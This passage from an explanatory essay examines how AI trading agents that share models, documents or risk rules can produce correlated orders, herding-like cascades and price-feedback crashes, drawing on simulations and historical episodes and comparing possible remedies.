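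Hansen and Lee partly accept this. They write that firms may also use AI to interpret information, which in their experiment would mean using it to decide whether a signal is good or bad. Traders' signals could then become more alike and market movements more correlated. They also exclude the effects of many firms using the same model from their study.

Agreement among agents is much stronger evidence when their signals are independent than when they share one signal. Suppose ten agents all conclude that an asset is worth buying, and each is right 70% of the time. If their signals are independent, each multiplies the odds by 2.33, so together they make the odds 2.33¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the asset should cost 99.98. If the ten are copies with one shared reading, nine of the opinions add no information, so the odds are only 2.3 to 1 and the asset should cost 70.

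A market maker who assumes independence will therefore overshoot. As the purchases arrive, the price rises from 50 to 70, 84, 93 and 97, and ends up close to 100, but only the first increase is justified. The shared reading is wrong three times in ten, and the price then eventually has to fall from almost 100 to zero. If the signals were independent, a unanimous group of ten would be wrong only about once in 4,800 times.

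The agents may not be willing to pay those prices. An agent that values the asset at 70 and ignores other traders, as most did in the experiment, would stop buying once the price reached 70. The price could still rise past 70 in two ways. The agents could all send market orders at the same moment, before any of them sees the price move. Or they could learn from past trades but make the same mistake as the market maker, treating the other copies as independent. The second buyer would then value the asset at 84 and the third at 93, and each would be willing to buy. So better reasoning about other traders could make the overshoot worse, unless it includes the possibility that they are copies.

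A market maker could learn to recognise copies of one model, because they agree far more often than independent traders would. Ten independent traders whose signals are each right 70% of the time all agree in only about 3% of cases. But the market maker would need to know which orders come from which agents. Orders are usually anonymous, so it sees only that there is a lot of buying.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, measured how far the assumption of independence fails. Between February and November 2026, Zhang's system separately prompted Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were to buy about 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after the market had fallen. The majority correctly predicted whether the stock would rise or fall over the next month or so in 59.9%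 of cases, compared with 64.9% if the models had erred independently. By Zhang's measure, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The three have different developers, so their agreement didn't come from a shared base model.

Those figures probably overstate the agreement, because Zhang didn't count advice to hold a stock as a call. 205 of DeepSeek's 746 calls were to sell. Most of these must have come when at least one other model made no call, so the disagreement isn't reflected in the 97%. The data also cover less than a year and only one large market fall. Still, a market maker who treated a unanimous buy from these models as three independent pieces of evidence would have badly overestimated its accuracy. If rises and falls are equally likely, three independent models that are each right 60% of the time should be right 77% of the time when they agree, but these were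 right only about 60% of the time.

Hansen and Lee's market simulations also depend on traders receiving independent signals. When traders behaved like the AI agents in the experiment, prices converged quickly to the asset's true value over 100 trading periods because new signals kept correcting earlier errors. If every trader had the same single signal, there would be nothing left to learn after the first trade. Even with independent signals, a few markets ended with prices far from the true value when traders behaved like the agents that had been told when to herd. After 100 periods, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three quarters of these simulations, but it was off by 99.99 in the worst case.

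### What breaks the agreement

Cascades are fragile. In the fixed-price example, the third trader buys despite a bad signal because the odds are still 1.3 to 1 in favour. If a public report now says that the asset is worthless, and such reports are right just 57% of the time, the odds fall below even. A trader with a bad signal will then sell, which ends the cascade. The number of people who have joined it makes no difference, because everyone knows that only the first few used their own information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch regard this fragility as the main difference between cascades and conformity based on social pressure, which gets stronger as more people conform.

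A common response is harder to break at a fixed price. If every copy shares a reading that is right 70% of the time, a contrary report that is right 60% of the time leaves the odds at about 1.6 to 1, and they all keep buying. To change any agent's decision, the report has to be more reliable than the shared reading, and the agents have to interpret it correctly. The flaw that led them to misread the first report could also make them misread the second.

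When a cascade breaks, traders go back to their own signals, which differ, so some buy and others sell. Their trades gradually reveal the evidence that the cascade had hidden. Copies of one model share the same reading of the evidence, so if new evidence overturns it, they all switch from buying to selling at once, and the correction can be as sharp as the original mistake.

Revealing what others know would end a mistaken cascade, because traders would see how little evidence it was based on and how much had gone unused. If the traders were copies of one model, they would see only the same interpretation repeated many times. Revealing the copies' choices wouldn't help either, since they didn't rely on each other's choices. It could even make them more confident if they mistook the other copies for independent traders. A regulator that published more data on who is selling might therefore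 fail to calm an AI-driven sell-off.

### Private inputs and shared documents

Real trading agents have different inputs. A bank's agent may have access to client orders, a hedge fund's agent may use data the fund pays for, and every agent has information about its own positions. If these inputs differ enough, agents on the same base model could behave much like the traders in herding theory.

But some of these inputs aren't information in the sense herding models use, because they aren't evidence of what an asset is worth. A client who needs cash for a house gives the agent a reason to sell, and an agent that already holds as much of a stock as its limits allow can't buy more, however good the news. Such differences make orders less alike and so reduce the immediate effect on the price, but they don't correct a shared misreading. Proprietary data can, because it contains evidence that the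 other agents lack.

*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song, 2026) directly tested the effect of shared inputs. The agents traded cryptocurrencies on historical minute-by-minute prices and could look up documents before deciding (retrieval). Song varied the fraction of documents that the agents had in common, from none to all. The agents never communicated, and they all saw the same market data and followed the same cautious risk rules.

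The average correlation between two agents' actions rose steadily as they shared more documents, from 0.04 with none shared to 0.41 with all shared. The agents' combined position also became more volatile, while average profits did not systematically improve. The agents couldn't observe one another, so this is a common response to the shared documents, although Song calls it herding.

When agents in the study read separate documents, they traded almost independently even though they saw the same prices, which suggests that private inputs can protect strongly against correlated trading. When they read the same documents, their trades became substantially correlated without any imitation, though the correlation stayed far below one even with complete overlap. The study covers one type of asset, and it replayed past prices, so the agents' trades couldn't move the market. Real agents would probably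 fall between no overlap and complete overlap, because they would read the same major news services and add a few sources of their own.

Those extra sources of information may not be enough to make the agents trade differently. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0. Every agent has the same reading of the news, which is right 70% of the time, and a private signal that is right 60% of the time. If the news looks good, an agent with a good private signal values the asset at 78, and an agent with a bad one values it at 61. At a price of 50, they all buy. At a price of 70, the agents with good signals buy and those with bad signals sell. Private information can therefore make similar agents trade differently when the price already reflects their shared view of the news. It does this much less when the copies share a misreading that the rest of the market doesn't, because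 the price then starts out far from what they all think the asset is worth.

People who consult a model can lose the benefit of their own information in a similar way. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues show that a public signal only slightly more accurate than each person's private signal starts a cascade immediately. If the price is fixed and investors whose private signals are right 70% of the time all consult a model that is right 71% of the time, each does best by following the model. The crowd is then right 71% of the time, less than the 75% it would have reached without the model. Unlike the copies, these investors have independent evidence, but the model's small advantage is enough to stop them from trading on it.

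## Shared training and errors that do not average out

Even agents that share a model will rarely agree completely, but in a large market, slight agreement can outweigh all their differences.

### Why adding more agents stops helping

Suppose each of N agents places an order with variance σ², and any two agents' orders have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

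[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. Ross and colleagues call ρσ² a floor, because adding agents can't push the variance below it.

The same result can be expressed as an effective number of independent agents, meaning the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as that of the actual group. The average of n independent orders has a variance of σ²/n, so the effective number is

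N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, and 100 agents to 9.2. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, here 10, no matter how many agents are added. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this formula to majority votes among several answers to the same question. Zhang also used it to calculate that three models whose errors had a correlation of 0.96 were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

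### How large the imbalance gets

Suppose 10,000 traders each buy or sell one share every period. The table shows the typical imbalance, which is the standard deviation of excess demand, at different levels of correlation.

| Market | Average correlation between two traders | Effective number of independent traders | Typical imbalance (shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent traders | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
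| Cont-Bouchaud model, c = 0.9 | 0.0009 | 1,000 | 316 |
| Slightly correlated traders | 0.04 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Strongly correlated traders | 0.5 | 2 | 7,070 |

In the Cont-Bouchaud model, the correlation between two traders is 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 if they don't. At c = 0.9, the average trader shares a group with nine of the 9,999 others, so the average correlation is only 0.0009. If more traders join while c stays the same, the groups don't get larger, so the average correlation falls. The imbalance then grows only with the square root of the number of traders, whereas it would grow almost in proportion to that number if the correlation stayed fixed.

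Song found a correlation of 0.04 between trading agents that had no documents in common. Among 10,000 traders, that correlation would make the typical imbalance 20 times as large as with independent traders. With an estimate this low, the true correlation might well be zero. Still, private inputs that seem to make agents nearly independent in a small experiment may not be enough to prevent large imbalances in a large market.

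Ross and colleagues' measurements imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between different models for part of their trading behaviour. The Cont-Bouchaud model can match this only with a giant cluster. If the cluster contains a fraction S of all traders, two randomly chosen traders both belong to it with probability S². Setting S² to 0.5 gives a cluster of about 71% of traders, which requires c to be about 1.74. This cluster would be present every day, whereas Cont and Bouchaud thought of a giant cluster as a brief panic.

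AI agents could produce the same imbalance without forming a cluster. If each agent follows a shared reading of the news about 85% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the correlation between two agents is again about 0.5. Roughly 85% of agents then take the same side of the market in each period, which is the same split as when 71% of traders make the same trade and the rest divide evenly.

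### Three providers and a market that looks normal

In the Cont-Bouchaud model, the groups can also be the customers of AI providers. Suppose three providers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of traders, and all customers of a provider make the same trade. Each provider's model is equally likely to buy or sell, independently of the others. Two randomly chosen traders use the same provider with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the average correlation between trades is 0.38, and the average trade has the same variance as it would with about 2.6 independent traders.

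If all three groups trade in every period, the whole market buys together or sells together a quarter of the time. In the remaining periods, the imbalance is equally likely to be 60%, 40% or 0% of all traders. Despite these large imbalances, excess kurtosis is −1, lower than for a normal distribution, because large moves are common. Even when every trader sells at once, the fall is only 1.6 standard deviations.

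If each provider's customers trade in only 5% of periods, excess kurtosis rises to 8.5, although all three groups make the same trade only about once in 32,000 periods. If they trade in a third of periods, excess kurtosis is exactly zero. Fat tails are therefore an unreliable sign of this kind of concentration, because three models could be behind every order in the market while excess kurtosis matched that of a normal distribution.

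A better measure is excess demand as a share of all orders. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) proposes tracking it in simulations. The share averages 50% when the three groups always trade, compared with about 0.8% for 10,000 independent traders. It is also high when the groups trade rarely, because usually only one is active at a time. In a real market, the calculation would have to exclude dealers who take the other side of customers' orders, because otherwise purchases and sales would always balance.

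Each provider's share of customers may also differ from its share of trading at a given moment. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) examines how the text that agents read can change which model families trade, even when the mix of installed models stays the same. If a report prompts only the largest provider's customers to trade, all the agents trading at that moment use one provider's models.

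### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

The example assumes that the three providers' models decide independently, which is doubtful. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges of written text, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.44. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

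The correlation between models' errors can exaggerate how much the models have in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half the questions are easy and every model gets them right, while on the other half each model guesses independently, with an even chance of being right. The errors of any two models then have a correlation of one third, although the models share no misconceptions. In a market, orders based on such guesses would mostly cancel. The Colombian result is harder to explain this way because it concerns which wrong answer the models chose.

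One possible cause of shared errors is preference optimization, a training stage in which a model learns to give the answers that people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes similar errors among ten simulated traders, usually running on Llama 3.1 8B, to this stage. Ross and colleagues suggest both preference optimization and overlapping training data as causes, but did not test either.

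Their own experiment is the most direct test of whether trading models behave alike. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which differed in the gap between the asset's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five responses per scenario and fitted a straight line that predicted each model's orders from the price gap. Trading on this gap pushes the price towards the asset's value, so they treated the rest of each order as behaviour that doesn't correct the price. They measured how strongly this remainder was correlated between each of the 21 pairs of models.

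Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, whether capability was measured by users' votes or by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Even for a very large group of such models, the variance of the average remainder would not fall below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model, so ρ is about 0.5. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures.

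This conclusion goes further than the data allow. The 21 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them. A single weak model that responded erratically would lower six correlations at once, which could account for much of the apparent link with capability. The evidence on providers is even weaker. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and whichever seven were used, only three of the 21 pairs come from the same company. The experiment also didn't compare copies of one model, which is the case that matters most when many traders use the same provider.

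The remainder isn't necessarily a mistake, because the fitted line used only the price gap and left out sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions. Two competent models would probably react to these similarly, while a weak model might react more randomly. The correlation would then rise with capability even if no model made an error. Averaging five responses also removes some of each model's randomness, so individual orders are probably less correlated than the 0.5 figure suggests.

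Other simulations also suggest that the choice of model matters. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found substantial differences between model families when agents traded as buyers and sellers in an auction. Ren and colleagues describe a simulated stock market in which changing the underlying model changed how the market behaved.

A mix of providers helps less when their models are more strongly correlated with one another. Suppose two agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.8 and two agents on different models have a correlation of 0.5. With 10,000 traders, the typical imbalance is about 8,900 shares if everyone uses one model and 7,800 if they are divided 50:30:20 among three, a reduction of 12%. If the three models were independent of one another, the imbalance would be about 5,500 shares, 38% less than with one model.

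### The same agents with good and bad information

Agents that agree on the right price can push the market there faster, so strong correlation isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each agent saw recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the asset's value. The other traders bought and sold at random.

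As language-model agents replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. In markets made up entirely of these agents, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller with models that traded more aggressively in response to it. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap because it traded most cautiously.

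In another experiment, every agent received eight pieces of commentary in each round. When the comments were mixed, every order still pushed the price in the right direction. When all eight falsely stated that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high, the average gap in all-AI markets rose to five to seven times the gap in a market with only random traders. Under the false commentary, only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

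The false commentary also told agents to trade on the lower value. An agent that obeyed would aim for a price at least a fifth too low, so the experiment's design made large errors almost inevitable. The results show that the agents trusted the commentary over the estimate they had received, which is a serious weakness. But they don't isolate the effect of correlation, which would require comparing these agents with others that received equally false but conflicting comments, so that their errors could cancel. Real news is also seldom unanimous, and the experiment had only three runs for each condition.

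### When everyone uses the best model

The usual argument against many decision-makers relying on the same model, known as monoculture, comes from farming. A single crop may give the best harvest in normal years, but one disease can destroy all of it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even under normal conditions.

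In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it usually gets its own first choice. Under fairly general conditions, an independent first choice is better on average than a second choice from an equally accurate list.

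An algorithm that is only slightly more accurate than the firms' own rankings may not make up for this loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is always some higher level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. This happens because a firm that switches to the algorithm also takes better candidates away from its competitor, and neither firm considers that harm when it decides.

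In an example from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), two firms use AI agents to judge applicants, half of whom are highly productive. The agents can read either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. When they read different documents, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% when both read the same documents. This loss of four percentage points is modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how large the loss can get in a related hiring market, and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk there.

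These results don't carry over directly to trading. A candidate can work for only one firm, whereas many traders can buy the same stock, though each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. The Minority Game is closer to trading because it rewards players for avoiding the crowd. In the pilot by Chong and colleagues, winners gained a point in each round and losers lost one. A single agent on the stronger model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) earned 0.11 points more per round than the agents on the weaker one (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). With two or three stronger agents the advantage disappeared, and with six among the 11 players it became a loss of 0.33 points.

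Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. After any history of results, the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, and the stronger agents tend to pick the other. If the two sides count as +1 and −1, a weaker agent's average vote is 0.078 towards the side the weaker agents favour, and a stronger agent's is 0.474 against it. The two groups balance when stronger agents make up 0.078 ÷ (0.078 + 0.474), or 14%, of the players. Above that share, the side the stronger agents pick tends to be the majority.

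In the pilot, the advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%. This is close to the predicted share, but the match may be luck, because with so little data the prediction could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%. The lone agent's estimated advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so there may be no advantage.

If the pattern is real, it gives firms a reason to abandon a model that has become too popular. But in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, both firms keep the shared algorithm even though it leaves them worse off. Trading firms are probably somewhere in between. Crowded trades become less profitable, which encourages firms to look for different ones, but a firm that sells during a crash doesn't pay for the losses its sales cause others.

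### Copies that try to differ

A firm could keep its model and have its agent act a little randomly. In theory, this preserves the stronger agents' advantage in the Minority Game, but only if they act more randomly as their share grows. The private random numbers in Chong and colleagues' pilot lowered the correlation between stronger agents from 0.24 to 0.01 in games with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in games with six, but hardly changed it in games with three. Even the lone stronger agent lost its advantage, perhaps because randomness doesn't help an agent that has no one to avoid.

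Ballestero and colleagues tested more directly whether copies can avoid giving the same answer. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some had to match an unseen partner, some had to differ from one, and some received no reward for doing either. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

| Task | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
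|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Copies responded to the incentive to differ, but they still agreed almost seven times as often as people. Telling them that their partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. Raising the randomness setting also lowered agreement, as did giving each copy the age, job and background of a real person, but neither brought it down to the human level. Having each model list up to 100 possible answers and then pick one at random worked better, reducing agreement between copies to 12%.

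Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time even when they were supposed to differ, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1. Switching from copies to different models reduced agreement from 27% to 8%. Naming a city is very different from trading, but the drop is a reason to doubt that provider diversity is useless, especially as Ross and colleagues never tested copies.

Newer models may be better at choosing differently from their copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing one-round games against copies of themselves, without communication. In two-player games that rewarded different choices, several small open models came close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did far better. Because of the cost, Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test these two models in larger groups, where the small models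 generally did worse, and a market with thousands of copies is a much harder problem than a two-player game.

### Copies that disagree without trying

In some situations, copies of one model disagree without being asked to. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors. Thirty were separate copies of DeepSeek R1, each deciding whether to withdraw its money. The other 20 always stayed.

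An investor who leaves receives 1. The payoff from staying depends on θ, the strength of the fund's investments, and on how many others leave, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else leaves but 0.79 if the other 29 active investors do. Leaving is better when θ is below 0.5 and staying is better when θ is above about 0.77, whatever the others do.

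In these two ranges, all 30 copies made the same choice. Between them, some left and some stayed, even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set randomness to zero. In their written reasoning, some copies expected the rest to stay because that was best for everyone, while others assumed the worst or treated both choices as equally likely. Anand and colleagues think that several lines of reasoning were equally valid, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change which one the model followed.

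So even exact copies don't always form a single cluster of the Cont-Bouchaud kind. But the instructions stated θ exactly, so the copies disagreed about what other investors would do, not about the state of the fund. If a misleading report had convinced all 30 that θ was 0.45 when it was really 0.8, they would presumably all have left. The wording of a shared prompt can also shift the whole group. When the researchers described the same payoffs without mentioning funds or money, fewer copies chose the equivalent of leaving.

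When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all reasoned the same way and left if their estimate was below a certain threshold. With θ at 0.55 and estimates off by up to 0.05, 16 left and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed. When estimates were off by at most 0.01, nearly all the copies left if θ was just below the threshold and nearly all stayed if it was just above. A small deterioration in the fund could then cause a mass withdrawal without any change in how the copies reasoned.

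The correlation between agents therefore depends on the situation, and a value measured in calm markets may not hold in a crisis. Qiu and Han argue that agents can make different forecasts in normal times and still share blind spots, because they detect the same market features and only weight them differently. They prove that similar features limit how far forecasts can differ, but not that the differences shrink under stress. To test this, they propose exposing two groups of agents to a large shock. Agents would disagree equally within each group in calm periods, but those in one group would have similar internal features and those in the other would have different ones. They have not yet reported results.

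## Price feedback: selling that causes more selling

Price feedback can connect agents that run on different models, read different news and never observe one another. Its strength depends on how much additional selling a price fall triggers.

### The loop gain

Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1%, and this triggers automatic sales that lower it by a further g%. The number g is the loop gain, the further price fall that automatic selling causes for each unit of initial fall. The second fall triggers sales that lower the price by g²%, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total is

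total fall = initial fall × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = initial fall ÷ (1 − g)

At g = 0.5, a 1% fall becomes 2%, and at g = 0.9 it becomes 10%. At g = 1, each round of selling lowers the price as much as the one before, so the fall continues until something stops it, such as sellers running out of shares or the exchange halting trading.

This is the formula for the amplification of weak news below the Ising critical point, with g in place of β. So a market can have a critical point even if no agent imitates another, and hiding agents' orders from one another wouldn't remove it as long as they can see the price. One difference is that a falling price also attracts buyers. If automatic sales would lower the price by 0.9% for each 1% fall, but bargain hunters raise it by 0.4%, g is 0.5 instead of 0.9.

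Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives g for AI agents that manage people's savings. In this derivation, g depends on how much of the market the agents manage, what fraction of that money follows a selling rule, how much the agents sell under that rule when the price falls by a given amount, and how far those sales move the price.

Suppose a client has $100 and never wants to have less than $80. The agent keeps three times the $20 cushion, or $60, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the client has $94 and the cushion is $14, so the agent should hold only $42 in shares. The fall has already reduced the holding to $54, so the agent sells $12. It therefore sells 1.2% of the client's original wealth for each 1% fall in the market.

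Suppose accounts like this hold wealth equal to 10% of the market's value, and selling 1% of the market lowers the price by 5%. A 1% fall then leads to sales of 0.12% of the market, which lower the price by another 0.6%. So g is 0.6, and the total fall is 2.5 times the initial one. If the accounts grew to one sixth of the market, which Kohli calls the critical share, g would reach 1.

The calculation assumes that price impact is linear. If it follows the square-root law, the selling eventually stops by itself. Suppose a 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by another 1.5%. With linear impact, g is 1.5 and the fall does not stop by itself. With square-root impact, the price stops falling at 4%, because a 4% fall triggers four times as much selling as a 1% fall but has only twice the impact, or 3%, which adds to the initial 1%. An initial fall of 10% would end at 16%, so large shocks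 are amplified proportionally less than small ones.

That is reassuring only if the square-root law holds in a crash, which is uncertain. Kohli also notes that price impact rises with volatility, so the loop gain could increase while prices are falling.

### 1987, 2007 and 2010

The rule in the example is a simple form of portfolio insurance, which many institutions used in the 1980s. According to Kohli, such formulas governed $60–90 billion of shares in October 1987, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling in the crash. The Dow Jones fell by 22.6% on 19 October. An institution following its formula would have sold that day even without knowing what the others were doing.

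Other investors may not have known how much of this selling to expect. Kohli cites a 1992 paper by Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer that links the crash to an underestimate of how widespread portfolio insurance was. Investors who know that a wave of selling is mechanical can see it as a chance to buy. Those who mistake it for a sign of bad news may stay away or sell too, which raises g.

In August 2007, quantitative funds, which choose stocks with statistical models, had similar positions and cut them at the same time. Borrowing can force funds to cut their positions when prices fall. Suppose a fund holds $500 million of shares, bought with $100 million of its own money and $400 million of borrowed money. If the shares fall by 2%, they are worth $490 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $90 million. To return to holding five times its own money, the fund must sell $40 million of shares,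 which leaves it with $450 million. This rule is mathematically the same as portfolio insurance with a multiple of five and a minimum of zero, although its purpose is to limit borrowing rather than to protect savings.

The sales lower the prices of stocks that similar funds own, and those funds then have to sell as well. One fund can force another to sell even if neither knows the other exists. Because the funds sell the stocks they have in common, they can suffer severe losses without a crash in the whole market.

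The Flash Crash of 2010 was much faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that prices fell by about 9%, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion in market value, and recovered within the hour. A large sell program was involved, and liquidity thinned as volatility rose. This adds the loop Bouchaud describes, in which volatility makes dealers withdraw, so each further sale moves the price more. The quick recovery suggests that there were too few buyers for the amount being sold, since companies are unlikely to have lost and regained that much value in an hour.

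*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a threshold at which dealers' willingness to trade collapses. It also finds hysteresis, which would make such a collapse harder to reverse than to start.

None of the three episodes required language models, or even much agreement about what assets were worth. But we can't tell from them how much of each fall came from feedback, because real crashes also involve bad news and frightened people.

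### Shared opinions and shared risk rules

Kohli asked whether AI financial advisers could recreate these conditions. The model contains 20 large US stocks and a few thousand client accounts. The stocks' underlying returns come from randomly chosen blocks of real daily data from 1990 to 2022. Each account has an agent that forms views on the stocks and updates the portfolio when the client talks to it. Clients talk to their agents more often after large market moves.

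The agents also run an automatic risk check every day. Half of them have a volatility target, which sells some of the client's shares when recent price swings have been large. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which sells half of the client's shares after a loss of more than 15%. The agents are simple formulas, not language models. Kohli set the correlation between different providers' views using Ross and colleagues' estimate, and based the providers' sizes on chatbot usage, 80.5% of which goes to one provider.

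Kohli found that in the worst 1% of cases, the agents' trades pushed the whole market down over five days by 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The drop grew roughly with the square root of the agents' share, with no threshold in this range at which it became explosive.

Even when Kohli made price impact linear and gave every agent a risk rule, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06 as the agents' share rose to 20%. By the formula above, that would make an initial fall just 6% larger. Most of the selling in the model must therefore have a different cause, and Kohli's other results suggest that the agents are responding in the same way to the same market swings. Their volatility targets react mainly to swings that would have happened without the agents, and every agent measures those swings in the same way. Leaving the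 loop gain out of an index for predicting tail selling also did not change the index's accuracy.

This doesn't rule out strong feedback in real markets. The model advances one day at a time, so it can't represent a loop that runs within minutes, like the one in 2010.

Kohli's most surprising result is that tail selling did not increase when more agents used the same provider. With the measured provider shares, the agents' views were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, but this hardly affected the market as a whole. An agent that likes one stock usually pays for it by selling another. If many agents share its view, they all buy the first stock and sell the second, but the total amount invested in shares barely changes. The risk rules are different because they require agents to reduce all their shareholdings at once.

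Kohli tested this by making agents act more strongly on their views. Large five-day moves in single stocks relative to the market grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, while tail selling barely changed, from 1.95% to 1.86%. The crowding resembles what happened to quantitative funds in 2007, while market-wide selling is closer to what happened with portfolio insurance in 1987.

However, this result depends on agents mostly having views about which stocks are better than others. A shared misreading of news about the whole economy would be more dangerous. When Kohli made all agents too pessimistic for five days, their trades lowered the market by about 1.2%, no matter how evenly clients were divided among providers. When only one provider's agents made the error, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40% and 0.19% if it served 10%. Spreading clients across more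 providers therefore reduces the damage from one provider's mistake, but not from a mistake that all providers make.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, from a fall of about 40%, and the 1998 crisis by 2.5 points. The 2008 and 2022 declines were no deeper, because the agents had sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point. So this kind of selling seems to be a problem mainly in fast crashes.

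### Which remedies work

Kohli then tested several remedies on identical simulated markets in which agents managed 5% of all shares:

| Remedy | Change in tail selling |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten providers | 0% (±5) |
| Make advice much more personal | +6% (±3) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limit agents' trading when their combined orders are large | −35% (±4) |
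| Give agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Combine the last three | −63% (±4) |

The limit took effect when agents' combined orders reached 20% of normal daily trading, and held them to 10%. Used alone, it applied on about 15% of days, which would be a considerable nuisance. Combined with the other two remedies, it was needed on only 0.7% of days, because they had already spread out the selling. The combination had no measurable cost for clients.

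The best remedy depends on the rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail selling by 65%, but spreading trades over five days cut it by only 19%. Slower trading can't change the market swings that trigger the rule, but different settings make agents react to them at different times. When every agent had a drawdown rule, spreading trades cut tail selling by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect, probably because clients with different portfolios already reach the 15% loss at different times.

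Market-wide circuit breakers were a major part of the response to the 1987 crash. In the US, they halt trading in all shares when the market has fallen by 7% in a day. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it doesn't change the rules that make agents sell. Kohli also points out that it comes late.

The percentage reductions in the table are more reliable than the absolute size of the effect. Under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, the combination reduced tail selling by between 59% and 70%. But without any remedy, tail selling ranged from 0.93% to 3.09% of the market's value when Kohli halved the strength of price impact or raised it by half. Even the standard settings gave 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another.

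The absence of a critical share is also uncertain, because one of the three simulated markets collapsed in a variation where price impact could rise up to threefold in turbulent markets. In the market that collapsed, the agents' effect on prices grew without limit. All three markets remained stable with the combined remedy. There isn't yet enough data on AI-managed money to know which version is closest to reality.

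The model also has no professional traders who respond strategically to the agents. Some might buy what the agents sell, which would reduce the fall in price. Others might sell first because they expect the agents to follow. Staged execution could make this easier, since a sale spread over five days gives other traders time to notice it.

### When the language model decides whether to sell

In Kohli's model, a fixed rule determines when agents sell. Wang and Saxena studied what happens if a language model makes that decision instead. They showed three language models 108 market situations, three times each, and recorded whether each model would buy, sell or hold. They then simulated a market for a single stock with hundreds of agents that bought, sold or held with the same probabilities as the language models.

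The models reacted very differently to falling prices. Without any news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. If its position was already losing money, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

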